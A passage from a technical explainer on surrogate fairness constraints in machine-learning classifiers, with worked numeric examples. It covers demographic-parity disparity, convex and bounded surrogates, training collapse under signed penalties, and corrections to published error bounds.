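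A wider comparison covered six data sets, with the linear methods set to require a surrogate disparity of exactly 0. On Adult and a set of Dutch census records, these methods gave reasonably low disparities with a linear kernel and much higher ones with the RBF kernel. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the RBF kernel gave lower disparities than the linear one, but disparities were high with both.

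This result depends partly on how Lohaus and colleagues chose the other settings. They picked the regularisation strength and kernel width that gave the most accurate model, whereas Donini and colleagues pick the fairest model among those above a given accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues report that selection rules of this second kind tend to make the linear methods fairer, but object that it is then unclear whether the surrogate or the choice of settings caused the improvement. That is a reasonable objection when the aim is to explain the surrogate's effect, but a developer who only wants a fair model may not mind, as long as the search checks the exact disparity.

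### Donini's closeness condition

Donini and colleagues knew that the linear surrogate could be inaccurate and gave a condition under which it is not. Let sign(f(x)) be 1 for an accepted person and −1 for a rejected one. For demographic parity, the condition is

½ · |average of sign(f(x)) − f(x) over group a| + ½ · |average of sign(f(x)) − f(x) over group b| ≤ Δ

For equality of opportunity, which is the criterion in their paper, the averages cover only people whose true outcome is positive.

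A group's average sign is twice its acceptance rate minus 1, so the difference between the two average signs is 2·DDP. Under the condition, that difference is within 2Δ of m_a − m_b. Therefore

|DDP| ≤ ½ · |m_a − m_b| + Δ

If Δ is small, a small linear surrogate disparity guarantees a small exact disparity. For the ten applicants, the two groups' average signs are 0.6 and −0.6, and both have an average score of 0, so the smallest possible Δ is 0.6. The guarantee is therefore |DDP| ≤ 0.6, which is no more informative than the acceptance rates.

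Donini and colleagues present Δ, which a developer can compute from data, as a way to judge the quality of the approximation. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this check comes too late to be useful. The condition on Δ is non-convex, so adding it to training would bring back the difficulty that the linear surrogate was meant to avoid. Donini and colleagues check it only after training, when the developer can already compute the exact disparity by counting the model's decisions.

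The condition would be more useful if a small Δ held for every model of a given type, because it would then apply before training. Lohaus and colleagues doubt that a suitable type exists. Linear classifiers with an intercept are not suitable with any of the usual feature sets. If all the weights are 0 and the intercept is 0.001, the model gives everyone a score of 0.001 and accepts them all. The difference sign(f(x)) − f(x) is then 0.999 for each person, so Δ must be at least 0.999.

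### Curved surrogates and the convex-concave method

A convex curve could follow the step more closely than a straight line does, but the surrogate disparity would then be one convex function minus another, which is generally not convex.

One such curve is the softplus function, log(1 + e^r), which is close to 0 for very negative scores and close to r for large positive ones. Zafar's team used the concave function min(0, r) in a companion paper in 2017. It measures how far below the threshold a group's rejected members are, and is 0 for everyone accepted. The table shows the resulting signed disparities after adding a shift t to the ten applicants' scores.

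| Shift t | Exact DDP | g(r) = r | g(r) = min(0, r) | g(r) = log(1 + e^r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.21 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

All three surrogate disparities are 0 at t = 0, where the exact disparity is largest. This is because group b's scores are group a's with the signs reversed, and g(r) − g(−r) is a multiple of r for each of the three functions g. The surrogate disparity at t = 0 is therefore a multiple of group a's average score, which is 0.

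Both curved surrogates also have the wrong sign at one of the other shifts. Starting from t = 1.5, gradient descent on the absolute softplus disparity would move the shift towards 0 and raise the absolute exact disparity from 0.2 to 0.6.

Zafar's team handled the non-convexity with a convex-concave procedure. Take the limit

average of min(0, f(x)) over group a − average of min(0, f(x)) over group b ≤ ε

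In a linear classifier, the term for group b is convex once it has its minus sign, so only the concave term for group a keeps the problem from being convex. The procedure replaces that term with its linear tangent at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats with a new tangent at the solution. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so weights that meet the simplified limit also meet the original surrogate limit. The opposite limit works the same way with the groups swapped.

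Each round is easy to solve, but the sequence may end at a local optimum. Lohaus and colleagues found that min(0, r) approximates the exact disparity better than a straight line does, though still poorly, especially for classifiers that accept some people and reject others. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, repeated the comparison on similar artificial data and found that neither function captured the exact disparity. The companion method therefore gives up the guarantee of a global optimum for a modestly better approximation.

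### Paired upper and lower bounds

Zhang and colleagues keep the problem convex by using two surrogates, a convex function κ to stop the model from favouring group a and a concave function δ to stop it from favouring group b. They start from the form of the DDP in which both rates have a plus sign, and replace the steps to get

U(f) = average of κ(f(x)) over group a + average of κ(−f(x)) over group b − 1

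L(f) = average of δ(f(x)) over group a + average of δ(−f(x)) over group b − 1

For a linear classifier, an upper limit on U and a lower limit on L are both convex constraints. The same three researchers published a version of the method in 2019, in which one possible pair is κ(r) = max(0, 1 + r) and δ(r) = min(1, r). This κ is never below the step and this δ is never above it, so the DDP always lies between L and U.

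For the ten applicants, U is 2.2 and L is −1. The DDP always lies between −1 and 1, so these bounds do not narrow its range. Other data would not help much, because κ(r) − δ(r) is 1 for scores between −1 and 1 and |r| beyond that. This makes U − L at least 2 for every model on every data set, which is as wide as the DDP's whole range. A developer who required U ≤ ε and L ≥ −ε would therefore find no solution for any ε below 1.

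Zhang and colleagues instead set the limits with a theorem they prove, which converts a limit on the exact disparity into looser limits on U and L. The conversion uses D, the largest disparity that any classifier could have on the data. They find D with a classifier that accepts exactly those people whose features are at least as common in group a as in group b. If D is within the limit on the exact disparity, every classifier meets that limit and training needs no constraint. In one of their examples, 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades, and a college decides on grades alone. Whether the college accepts everyone, no one, only those with high grades or only those with low grades, the acceptance rates differ by at most 0.03.

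With the pair κ and δ above, the theorem guarantees |DDP| ≤ ε if U ≤ ε + 1 − D and L ≥ −(ε + 1 − D). But U − L is at least 2, so both conditions can hold only if 2(ε + 1 − D) ≥ 2, which means ε ≥ D. The constraints that guarantee this limit on |DDP| can therefore be satisfied only on data where every classifier already meets it.

Lohaus and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the 2019 version to their two-feature data. No solution existed if the upper and lower limits on the DDP were equal and at most 1.13, or if the lower limit was 0 and the upper limit was at most 1.95. Since the DDP cannot exceed 1, every limit that would have restricted it was infeasible. They conclude that such guarantees often either apply to no model or are too loose to ensure meaningful fairness.

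Zhang and colleagues nonetheless report that their models were fairer and more accurate on real data than those from earlier methods. The surrogates may therefore still be useful if a developer tunes the limits by trial and error, though without the guarantee. Lohaus and colleagues keep the same hinge-shaped bounds but use only one at a time, as a signed penalty, and adjust its weight until the exact disparity is close to 0.

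## Why can a fairness penalty make training collapse?

Training can collapse if the penalty is the signed surrogate disparity and the surrogate g is unbounded. Such a penalty has no lowest value, so training can keep reducing the objective by moving some people's scores further and further from the threshold. The decisions about these people soon stop changing, but the model's predictions for them can become extremely bad.

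The linear surrogate g(r) = r is the simplest example. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) notes the same flaw in two convex surrogates, whose penalties and rewards grow with a prediction's distance from 0.

An absolute or squared penalty is never below 0, so it cannot fall without limit. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, still prefer the signed form because an ordinary model usually favours one group, so the penalty only has to push in one direction. The linear surrogate disparity can also be 0 while the exact disparity is large. It may have to go well below 0 before the groups' acceptance rates are close, and an absolute penalty would discourage this. They therefore raise λ step by step and track the exact disparity.

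### The critical value of λ

The objective is the average logistic loss plus the signed penalty:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ · (average of g(f(x)) over group a − average of g(f(x)) over group b)

Bendekgey and Sudderth's theorem is about how the objective changes as one feature's weight w goes to minus infinity while the other weights stay fixed. It applies to features that are never negative, such as a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or 0.

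Suppose 12% of group a, 2% of group b and 8% of people with a positive true outcome have the feature. Positive outcomes make up 25% of the data, and g is linear. Lowering w by 1 lowers the score of everyone with the feature by 1. The average score falls by 0.12 in group a and by 0.02 in group b, so the surrogate disparity falls by 0.10 and the penalty by 0.10λ.

The loss rises only for people who have both the feature and a positive outcome. Once their scores are far below 0, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f(x))) is almost equal to −f(x), so each person's loss rises by about 1 when their score falls by 1. These people make up 2% of the data (8% of 25%), so the average loss rises by about 0.02. For people with the feature and a negative outcome, a lower score is a better prediction, and their loss approaches 0.

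Each further step therefore changes the objective by 0.02 − 0.10λ, which is zero at the critical value λ = 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. Far from the threshold, lowering w by another 1,000 adds 20 to the average loss and subtracts 100 from the surrogate disparity. At λ = 0.1, this raises the objective by 10, so training stops long before that. At λ = 0.3, it lowers the objective by 10, and the next 1,000 steps lower it by 10 again. An average loss of 20 is about 29 times that of a model that gives everyone a probability of one half.

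The general formula is

λ* = (μ_1 · p_1) / (δ⁻ · (μ_a − μ_b))

Here μ_1 is the feature's average among people with positive outcomes, and p_1 is their share of the data. The feature's averages in the two groups are μ_a and μ_b, and δ⁻ is the slope of g at very negative scores, which is 1 for the linear surrogate. The formula applies when μ_a is larger than μ_b. If μ_b is larger, the objective can fall as w goes to plus infinity. The rising loss then comes from people with negative outcomes, and the critical value is (μ_0 · p_0) / (δ⁺ · (μ_b − μ_a)), where μ_0 is the feature's average among those people, p_0 is their share of the data, and δ⁺ is the slope of g at very high scores. In their supplement, Bendekgey and Sudderth extend the result to features that can be negative.

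The critical value for the whole model is the smallest critical value of any feature. With the linear surrogate, every non-negative feature whose average differs between the groups has a finite critical value, so adding features can lower the model's critical value but never raise it. The critical value can even be 0. Suppose only one person has a certain job title, and that person belongs to group a and has a negative outcome. Lowering their score reduces both the loss and the penalty, so the objective has no lower bound for any λ above 0.

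With fixed features and a linear surrogate, the objective is convex for every λ, but above λ* it has no minimum, so gradient descent never converges. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for this failure, which may also occur at a smaller λ when several weights change together.

The collapse does little to reduce the exact disparity. In the example, the model eventually rejects everyone with the feature, which can lower the DDP by at most 0.12. After that, lowering w further changes no decisions, so the DDP stays the same.

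A hard limit on the surrogate disparity prevents this endless fall, because each finite limit corresponds to some λ between 0 and λ*. But if the limit must be far below 0 to make the exact disparity small, that λ is close to λ* and the prediction loss may have little influence on the model.

### An outlier and a rare feature

Bendekgey and Sudderth show this milder failure on artificial data with two features. Ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.89 and a DDP of 0.33. They then added a penalty and searched for a λ that lowered the DDP to 0.03. The linear surrogate and their log-sigmoid sum, defined below, both gave an accuracy of 0.74.

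Next they added one person with a positive outcome to group b, whose value of 1,000 on both features was far above everyone else's. This did not change the ordinary model, which already classified the person correctly, or the model with the log-sigmoid sum. With the linear penalty, accuracy dropped to 0.53 at the same DDP of 0.03.

The outlier raises group b's average for both features. In a group of 100 with an average of 5, for example, one value of 1,000 raises the average to about 15. Increasing the weights then lowers the penalty quickly, and the outlier's own loss stays near 0 because its high score is correct. The same outlier in group a did no harm. There, lowering the outlier's score reduces the penalty, but eventually makes a correct prediction wrong, and the outlier's loss then grows as fast as the penalty falls.

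The same problem can occur with real data. In Adult, a census dataset used to predict who earns a high income, the feature for working in protective services sets a critical λ of about 0.066 for demographic parity between men and women. Above that value, the feature's weight diverged and the average loss became huge. Accuracy barely changed, because only 4% of the records have the feature. A developer who tracks only accuracy and disparity could therefore miss the collapse, but would see it in the average loss or the largest weight.

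With the linear penalty, training on Adult collapsed before the exact disparity reached 0. This matters for the method of Lohaus and colleagues, who adjust λ until the exact disparity is close to 0. Their search needs one λ that leaves the disparity positive and another that makes it negative. Bendekgey and Sudderth object that, for some surrogates, there may be no λ that makes it negative.

### Learned features and weight decay

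In logistic regression the features are fixed, so the data determine λ*. A neural network learns the features that enter its last layer, and training can lower λ* by changing them. In the worst case, a feature is active only for members of group a with negative outcomes, which makes μ_1 and therefore λ* equal to 0. A network flexible enough to memorise its training data can learn such a feature. Using it to lower scores need not change any decisions, because the model may already reject all of these people. Many networks also meet the theorem's condition that features are never negative, because they compute them with the ReLU function, max(0, r). On CelebA photographs, Bendekgey and Sudderth's network collapsed almost immediately with the linear penalty.

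Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, adds c times the sum of the squared weights to the objective. In logistic regression this always stops the objective from falling forever, because a square eventually grows faster than the fairness penalty falls. The resulting model can still be bad. In the worked example at λ = 0.3, the objective falls by 0.01 per step, so the decay term stops w at about −0.005/c. With c = 0.0001, that is −50. If the other features contribute little to the score, the 2% of people with the feature and a positive outcome add about 1.0 to the average loss. Predicting a probability of one half for everyone would give an average loss of only 0.69. A larger c keeps w smaller but also shrinks the weights that the model needs for prediction.

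Weight decay is less effective in deep networks because they can spread an increase in their scores over many layers. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that if one layer's weights double in size, rebalancing the layers gives an equivalent network whose overall weight norm grows by a factor of only 2^(1/D), where D is the number of weight layers. With ten layers, the norm grows by about 7%.

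If the penalty is unbounded, weight decay can fail to prevent collapse in a deep network. In a ReLU network with D layers and no bias terms or normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by k multiplies the scores by k^D and the decay term by k². If the penalty falls faster than the loss rises as the scores grow, their sum eventually falls in proportion to k^D. With three or more layers, this fall outgrows the decay term for any decay coefficient c, so the objective again has no lower bound.

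### Surrogates that prevent collapse

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three replacements for the linear surrogate, all based on the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)).

The log-sigmoid difference uses surrogates with the same form as the logistic loss. It is simplest for the version of equality of opportunity that compares acceptance rates among people with negative outcomes. The surrogate is then g(r) = −log σ(−r) = log(1 + e^r), the softplus function. This is also the logistic loss for a person with a negative outcome, so the penalty only changes how much each person's loss counts. People with negative outcomes have weight 1 + λ/p_a0 in group a and 1 − λ/p_b0 in group b, where p_a0 and p_b0 are their shares of the whole data set, and everyone else keeps weight 1.

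As long as λ is at most p_b0, no weight is negative. The objective is then a weighted sum of ordinary losses, so it cannot fall below 0, and in logistic regression it is also convex. If people in group b with negative outcomes make up 30% of the data, λ = 0.15 halves their weight, and any λ up to 0.3 keeps it from becoming negative.

For demographic parity, the method uses −log σ(−r) for people with negative outcomes and log σ(r) for those with positive outcomes. With p_a and p_b as the groups' shares of the data, the weights are:

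| | Positive outcome | Negative outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 1 − λ/p_a | 1 + λ/p_a |
| Group b | 1 + λ/p_b | 1 − λ/p_b |

No weight is negative if λ is at most the smaller group's share of the data. That limit is 0.5 for equal groups but 0.05 if one group makes up 5% of the data. Above the limit, training can in theory collapse, though Bendekgey and Sudderth never observed this.

The surrogate max(0, r) has the same slopes as softplus far from the threshold and the same guarantee for Bendekgey and Sudderth's version of equality of opportunity. But training with it did collapse on COMPAS, the criminal records data, when λ was above the guaranteed range. Bendekgey and Sudderth point to the surrogate's kink at 0, which can make the objective non-convex for any λ above 0. In their tests, surrogates with kinks took about ten times as long to converge as smooth ones.

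The log-sigmoid sum starts from the form of the DDP in which both rates have a plus sign:

average of g(f(x)) over group a + average of g(−f(x)) over group b − 1, with g(r) = log(1 + e^r)/log 2

Both averages are positive, so the penalty is always above −λ and the objective has a lower bound for every λ, whatever the data or features. The sum is an upper bound on the DDP, so it only stops the model from favouring group a. Apart from constants, the penalty is the logistic loss for a model trained to accept everyone in group b and reject everyone in group a, so a very large λ produces a model that favours group b. Bendekgey and Sudderth also found that the log-sigmoid sum gave less accurate probabilities, perhaps because it penalises confident predictions.

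The sigmoid surrogate, g(r) = σ(r), takes values between 0 and 1, so the surrogate disparity lies between −1 and 1 and the penalty cannot fall below −λ. Its drawback is that, like any bounded surrogate, it is non-convex.

For example, the only accepted member of group b among the ten applicants has a score of 4, and raising that score to 1,000 changes no decisions.

| Measure | Value at score 4 | Value at score 1,000 | Objective has a lower bound for |
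|---|---|---|---|
| Exact DDP | 0.6 | 0.6 | every λ |
| Linear | 0 | −199.2 | no guaranteed λ above 0 |
| Log-sigmoid difference | −0.65 | −0.65 | λ up to the smaller group's share |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 2.04 | 2.04 | every λ |
| Sigmoid | 0.18 | 0.17 | every λ |

The log-sigmoid difference barely changes because this applicant is qualified, so a high score is correct. If the applicant were unqualified, raising the score would lower the surrogate disparity by about 200 but raise the average loss by about 100. The lower penalty would outweigh the higher loss only if λ exceeded 0.5, group b's share of the applicants.

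A surrogate that prevents collapse can still be inaccurate. Here, the log-sigmoid sum is more than three times the exact DDP, and the log-sigmoid difference has the wrong sign.

### The limit for an unrestricted model

Song and colleagues derive a similar limit for logistic loss and a linear penalty, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give each kind of person any score. They call this limit λ_max, and their results on when a surrogate leads to the right decisions apply only below it. Their λ multiplies the covariance between group membership and score, so its scale differs from the one used above.

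Consider everyone with the same features x. Let η be the probability that such a person has a positive outcome, η̄ the probability that they belong to group a, and π_A group a's share of the population. Define

S = η − λ(η̄ − π_A)

If the model gives these people a score of t, their average contribution to the objective is log(1 + e^t) − S·t. For large positive t, this is close to (1 − S)·t, which falls without limit if S is above 1. For very negative t, it is close to −S·t, which falls without limit if S is below 0. The objective therefore has a lower bound only if S lies between 0 and 1 for everyone. Strictly within that range, the best score satisfies σ(t) = S, so S acts as the person's probability of a positive outcome after a fairness adjustment.

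Suppose η = 0.1, η̄ = 0.9 and π_A = 0.5. Then S = 0.1 − 0.4λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.25. In general, the limit on λ is η/(η̄ − π_A) for people who are more likely than average to belong to group a, and (1 − η)/(π_A − η̄) for those who are less likely. λ_max is the smallest of these limits over the whole population.

This agrees with Bendekgey and Sudderth's theorem. For a feature that equals 1 for people with features x and 0 for everyone else, their formula gives the same limit multiplied by π_A(1 − π_A), which converts between the two scales. In the example, this changes the limit from 0.25 to 0.0625.

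Song and colleagues tested the limit in a simulation with two features, each restricted to values between −6 and 6. This restriction makes λ_max 1.1808, or about 0.295 on Bendekgey and Sudderth's scale. Without it, some likely members of group a would have an η arbitrarily close to 0, and λ_max would be 0. They trained models on 20,000 people and measured excess risk, how far the exact fairness-aware objective lies above its lowest possible value. Excess risk was lowest at the reference value, λ = 0.6, stayed small up to λ_max and rose steeply beyond it. Because the models had only three weights and a small amount of weight decay, their training objective still had a lower bound when λ exceeded λ_max, but their decisions became much worse.

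The limit also depends on the loss. Song and colleagues prove that no λ causes collapse with the exponential loss, e^(−y·f(x)), because this loss eventually grows faster than any linear penalty falls. The proof assumes that both outcomes are possible for every kind of person. In a finite data set, a flexible model can still lower the score of an individual member of group a whose recorded outcome is negative without increasing the loss.

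They also trained a classifier with the hinge loss and a linear penalty on 150,000 credit records. The positive outcome was serious late payment, and the groups were borrowers under 25 and everyone else. Without a penalty, the share of late payers the classifier detected differed by 0.127 between the groups. The gap fell to 0.0015 at λ = 0.9, with almost no change in the cost of errors, but reached 0.489 at λ = 2. Both the gap and the cost rose once λ exceeded about 1.1, so a developer who responded by raising λ further would make the gap worse. Song and colleagues explain that the hinge loss can counteract the penalty only up to a fixed strength, while the penalty's effect keeps growing with λ.

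## How closely can a smooth bounded surrogate follow the real disparity?

A smooth surrogate with values between 0 and 1 can follow the exact disparity as closely as a developer likes, if its curve is steep around the threshold and few people's scores fall in the steep part. But a steep curve is almost flat everywhere else, so a closer match to the exact disparity means a smaller gradient at most people's scores.

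### Three bounded surrogates

The scaled sigmoid multiplies the score r by a sharpness w > 0 before applying the logistic function:

g(r) = σ(w·r) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·r))

At w = 1 this is the sigmoid surrogate of Bendekgey and Sudderth. In logistic regression, σ(r) is the predicted probability, so this surrogate disparity is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. With larger values of w, the surrogate rises from 0 to 1 over a narrower range of scores. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, propose tuning w to the data.

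Padh and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 at the threshold towards 1:

g(r) = tanh(c·max(0, r))

They prove that the surrogate approaches the step function at every fixed score as c grows. But for any given c, people just above the threshold still count for very little. With c = 3, the value they chose, an accepted person with a score of 0.1 counts as 0.29 of an acceptance.

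The hyperbolic-tangent surrogate is 0 for everyone the model rejects, so its slope there is also 0. If group a has the higher acceptance rate, a penalty on the disparity lowers the scores of accepted people in group a. It also raises the scores of people in group b whom the model already accepts, which changes no decisions. The penalty has no direct effect on the scores of rejected people in group b, which change only because everyone's scores depend on the same parameters. The scaled sigmoid avoids this bias because it has a nonzero slope on both sides of the threshold.

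The smoothed step of Khatti and colleagues starts from the clipped score described earlier, which is r + ½ limited to the range 0 to 1. Its graph has two kinks, which come from the function max(0, u). They replace that function with a smooth one, where μ is a small positive number:

m(u) = ½(u + √(u² + μ))

g(r) = 1 − m(1 − m(r + ½))

Multiplying r by a factor α sharpens the step, as w does for the sigmoid. For very low scores, the formula gives about −μ/4, which is negligible when μ is small.

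The table compares these surrogates for the ten applicants, after adding a shift t to every score.

| Shift t | Exact DDP | σ(r) | σ(5r) | tanh(3·max(0, r)) | Smoothed step, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.041 | −0.001 | 0 | −0.001 |
| −2 | −0.2 | 0.002 | −0.195 | −0.200 | −0.197 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.177 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.594 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.002 | −0.195 | −0.196 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.041 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

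The plain sigmoid is far off at three of the five shifts, while the other surrogates are within about 0.01 of the exact disparity at all five. The others are this close partly because no score in the table is within 1 of the threshold. Padh and colleagues compared surrogates on artificial data, where people can be arbitrarily close to the boundary, and their surrogate still matched the exact DDP much better than the linear surrogate or min(0, r).

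### The surrogate gap

The surrogate gap is the exact disparity minus the surrogate disparity. Yao and colleagues write it as an identity, which follows from subtracting one formula from the other. Let e(r) be the error for one person, which is 1 − g(r) if the model accepts them and −g(r) if it rejects them. Then

surrogate gap = average of e(f(x)) over group a − average of e(f(x)) over group b

Training can lower the surrogate disparity, but nothing in the objective lowers the gap between the surrogate and exact disparities. If that gap is 0.1, a model with a surrogate disparity of 0 has an exact disparity of 0.1.

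The errors for the ten applicants show where the gap comes from.

| Score | People in a | People in b | Error with g(r) = r | Error with σ(r) | Error with σ(5r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.269 | −0.007 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.018 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| −4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.018 | above −10⁻⁸ |

With the linear surrogate, the error averages 0.8 in group a, all of it from the one person with a score of −4, and 0.2 in group b, so the gap is 0.6. With σ(r), the averages are 0.212 and −0.212, and almost all of the 0.423 gap comes from the eight people nearest the threshold.

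Large-margin points are people whose scores lie far from the threshold. Yao and colleagues used logistic regression on three data sets and counted outliers in a box plot of the scores as large-margin points. These made up 7.61% of Adult, 5.12% of COMPAS and 0.82% of Bank Marketing, a data set for predicting which bank clients will open a term deposit. The model accepted almost all of the large-margin points.

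With an unbounded surrogate, people far from the threshold can dominate the surrogate disparity, as in the earlier examples with outliers. A bounded surrogate counts each person as at most one acceptance, and its error is smallest for the people furthest from the threshold.

Bounded values also limit how much the surrogate disparity varies between samples. Yao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, the variance of the exact disparity is at most ¼(1/n_a + 1/n_b). The same limit applies to any surrogate with values between 0 and 1. With 500 people in each group, the standard deviation is at most 0.032, whereas unbounded surrogates have no such limit.

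The gap is a difference between two averages, so large errors can cancel. If the two groups have similar scores near the threshold, even σ(r) may have a small gap. For the ten applicants, the errors add up because group a has four people just above the threshold and group b has four just below it.

A model can also reduce a bounded surrogate disparity by becoming less confident, without changing any decisions. Dividing all ten scores by 10 keeps every decision the same but reduces the disparity measured by σ(r) from 0.177 to 0.0005. With σ(5r) it falls from 0.589 to 0.044, and with σ(50r) only from 0.600 to 0.589. Shrinking the scores usually increases the prediction loss, which is lower when people with positive outcomes have high scores and the rest have low scores. Under a strong penalty, though, a less confident model may still have the lowest objective. A value of w therefore means little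 without knowing how large the scores are.

### Bounding the exact disparity

A small surrogate disparity guarantees a small exact disparity if g is close to 0 or 1 for everyone. Suppose g lies between 1 − γ and 1 for each accepted person and between 0 and γ for each rejected person. Let A and B be the acceptance rates of groups a and b.

Group a's average of g is lowest if its accepted members are all at 1 − γ and its rejected members are all at 0, which gives (1 − γ)·A. Group b's average is highest if its accepted members are all at 1 and its rejected members are all at γ, which gives B + γ(1 − B), or γ + (1 − γ)·B. Therefore

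surrogate disparity ≥ (1 − γ)(A − B) − γ

If the absolute surrogate disparity is at most ε, rearranging gives an upper limit on A − B. Swapping the groups gives the same limit on B − A, so

|DDP| ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ)

For the ten applicants with σ(5r), ε is 0.5893 and γ is 0.0067, so the bound is 0.600, which equals the exact disparity. A smaller bound based only on ε and γ would therefore fall below the disparity in this example.

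Two published versions of the bound are smaller. Yao and colleagues give ½ε + γ, which is 0.301 here, and Khatti and colleagues give ε + γ, which is 0.596. Both are below the true value of 0.6.

Each error comes from a mismatch of scale. Yao and colleagues state their theorem for σ(w·r), but the proof in their appendix assumes a surrogate that passes through the origin and treats a rejected person's value as the negative of an accepted person's. The function 2σ(w·r) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, has these properties, and ½ε + γ is a correct bound for it when ε and γ are measured on this wider scale. For the ten applicants, the bound is ½ × 1.179 + 0.013 = 0.603. In their proof, Khatti and colleagues convert their surrogate to the wider scale and double ε, but leave γ unchanged when it should be doubled too. The corrected bound is ε + 2γ, which is again 0.603.

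Neither mistake affects the experiments, where both teams count the actual decisions. The mistake in ε + γ matters little when γ is small. The factor of ½ is more misleading, because it suggests that a limit of 0.1 on the surrogate disparity keeps the exact disparity near 0.05. A very sharp sigmoid almost equals the step, so the exact disparity could be about 0.1.

A more practical problem is that γ depends on the person closest to the threshold. If one person has a score of 0.01, σ(5r) gives them 0.512, so γ is at least 0.488. The bound is then at least 0.95 even if the surrogate disparity is 0. In a data set with thousands of people, someone will usually be that close.

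Yao and colleagues deal with this by allowing a number of exceptions. With the scale corrected, an argument like theirs gives

|DDP| ≤ ε + 2γ + ½(k_a/n_a + k_b/n_b)

where k_a and k_b are the numbers of people in each group whose values are further than γ from 0 or 1. The factor ½ applies because σ(w·r) is never more than ½ away from the correct decision. If each group has 500 people and 25 exceptions, the exceptions add 0.05 to the bound.

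Yao and colleagues argue from their version of this result that dealing with large-margin points would reduce the number of exceptions. But with a sigmoid, the exceptions are the people near the threshold. With γ = 0.01 and w = 5, they are everyone with a score between −0.92 and 0.92. At w = 50, the range shrinks to −0.092 to 0.092.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper about fairness for small subgroups, replaces the count of exceptions with a limit on how densely people cluster around the threshold. Its model gives each person a predicted probability p and accepts them if p is above ½. The surrogate is σ((p − ½)/τ), so a smaller τ means a sharper curve. Suppose that within a distance δ of the threshold, neither group's density of probabilities exceeds L. The surrogate gap is then at most

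4·L·τ·log 2 + 2e^(−δ/τ)

The area between the step and the curve is 2τ·log 2. Multiplying it by L limits one group's average error from people within δ of the threshold, and adding the two groups gives the first term. The second term covers people further from the threshold, whose errors are tiny. If L is 2, no band of probabilities one percentage point wide near the threshold contains more than 2% of a group. With L = 2, τ = 0.02 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.11, and halving τ halves it. The bound is conservative because errors above and below the threshold have opposite signs, so the first term could be half as large.

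This bound is more realistic for large data sets because it holds even if some people are at the threshold. However, L depends on the trained model, and a fairness penalty can increase L by moving people's scores towards the threshold, where the surrogate is least accurate.

The same paper proves that average predicted probabilities can miss the exact disparity almost entirely. Two groups whose probabilities lie just on either side of the threshold, as in the earlier example with clipped scores, have an exact disparity of 1 but almost equal averages. The averages can also differ when the exact disparity is 0. If everyone in group a has a probability of 0.99 and everyone in group b has 0.60, the averages differ by 0.39. Multiplying the difference in averages by a constant can't correct both errors. In logistic regression, the sigmoid surrogate with w = 1 has the same errors.

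### The price of sharpness

The slope of σ(w·r) is w·g·(1 − g), where g = σ(w·r). It is largest at the threshold, where it equals w/4, and falls off roughly as e^(−w·|r|) further away. Increasing w therefore raises the slope close to the threshold and lowers it elsewhere. The table gives the slope at two scores and the surrogate disparity of the ten applicants.

| Sharpness w | Surrogate disparity | Slope at score 0.1 | Slope at score 1 |
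|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.249 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 1.175 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.600 | 0.332 | about 10⁻²⁰ |

At w = 50 the surrogate disparity practically equals the real one, but the slope is about 10⁻²⁰ for eight of the ten applicants and even smaller for the other two. For accepted applicants, ordinary floating-point arithmetic may give a slope of exactly 0 because it rounds g to 1.

For a qualified member of group a with a score of 1, the average logistic loss falls by about 0.027 per unit increase in score, which pushes the score up during training. The absolute fairness penalty pushes it down, with a strength of λ/5 times the slope in the table. The penalty's push is stronger once λ exceeds 0.68 at w = 1, about 4 at w = 5, and about 10¹⁹ at w = 50. A developer who makes the surrogate sharper may therefore find that the same λ no longer has any effect, and wrongly conclude that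 the model is as fair as it can be.

Some loss of slope away from the threshold is desirable. Changing the decision about someone near the threshold usually raises prediction loss only slightly, because the model was unsure about them anyway, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* notes that smoothing around the threshold concentrates the gradient on such people. This concentration becomes a problem when the steep band is so narrow that it contains almost nobody. For someone at a distance d from the threshold, the slope is greatest when w is about 1.5/d, so a suitable w depends on how far from the threshold the decisions that need to change are.

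The smoothed step flattens much more slowly than the sigmoid. Far from the threshold, m(u) differs from a straight line by about μ/(4|u|), so the step's slope falls with the inverse square of the distance instead of exponentially. With μ = 0.01 and α = 50, the slope at a score of 1 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is small but still more than 10¹⁵ times the slope of σ(50r).

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters in practice. Padh and colleagues say that a larger c approximates the exact disparity better but makes the gradient behave worse, and they chose c = 3 by experiment. Yao and colleagues warn that too large a w makes training harder because gradients shrink. They cite their result on exceptions as a reason to choose a moderate w, since the bound can still be useful when a few people lie in the steep part of the curve.

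### Comparisons of surrogates on real data

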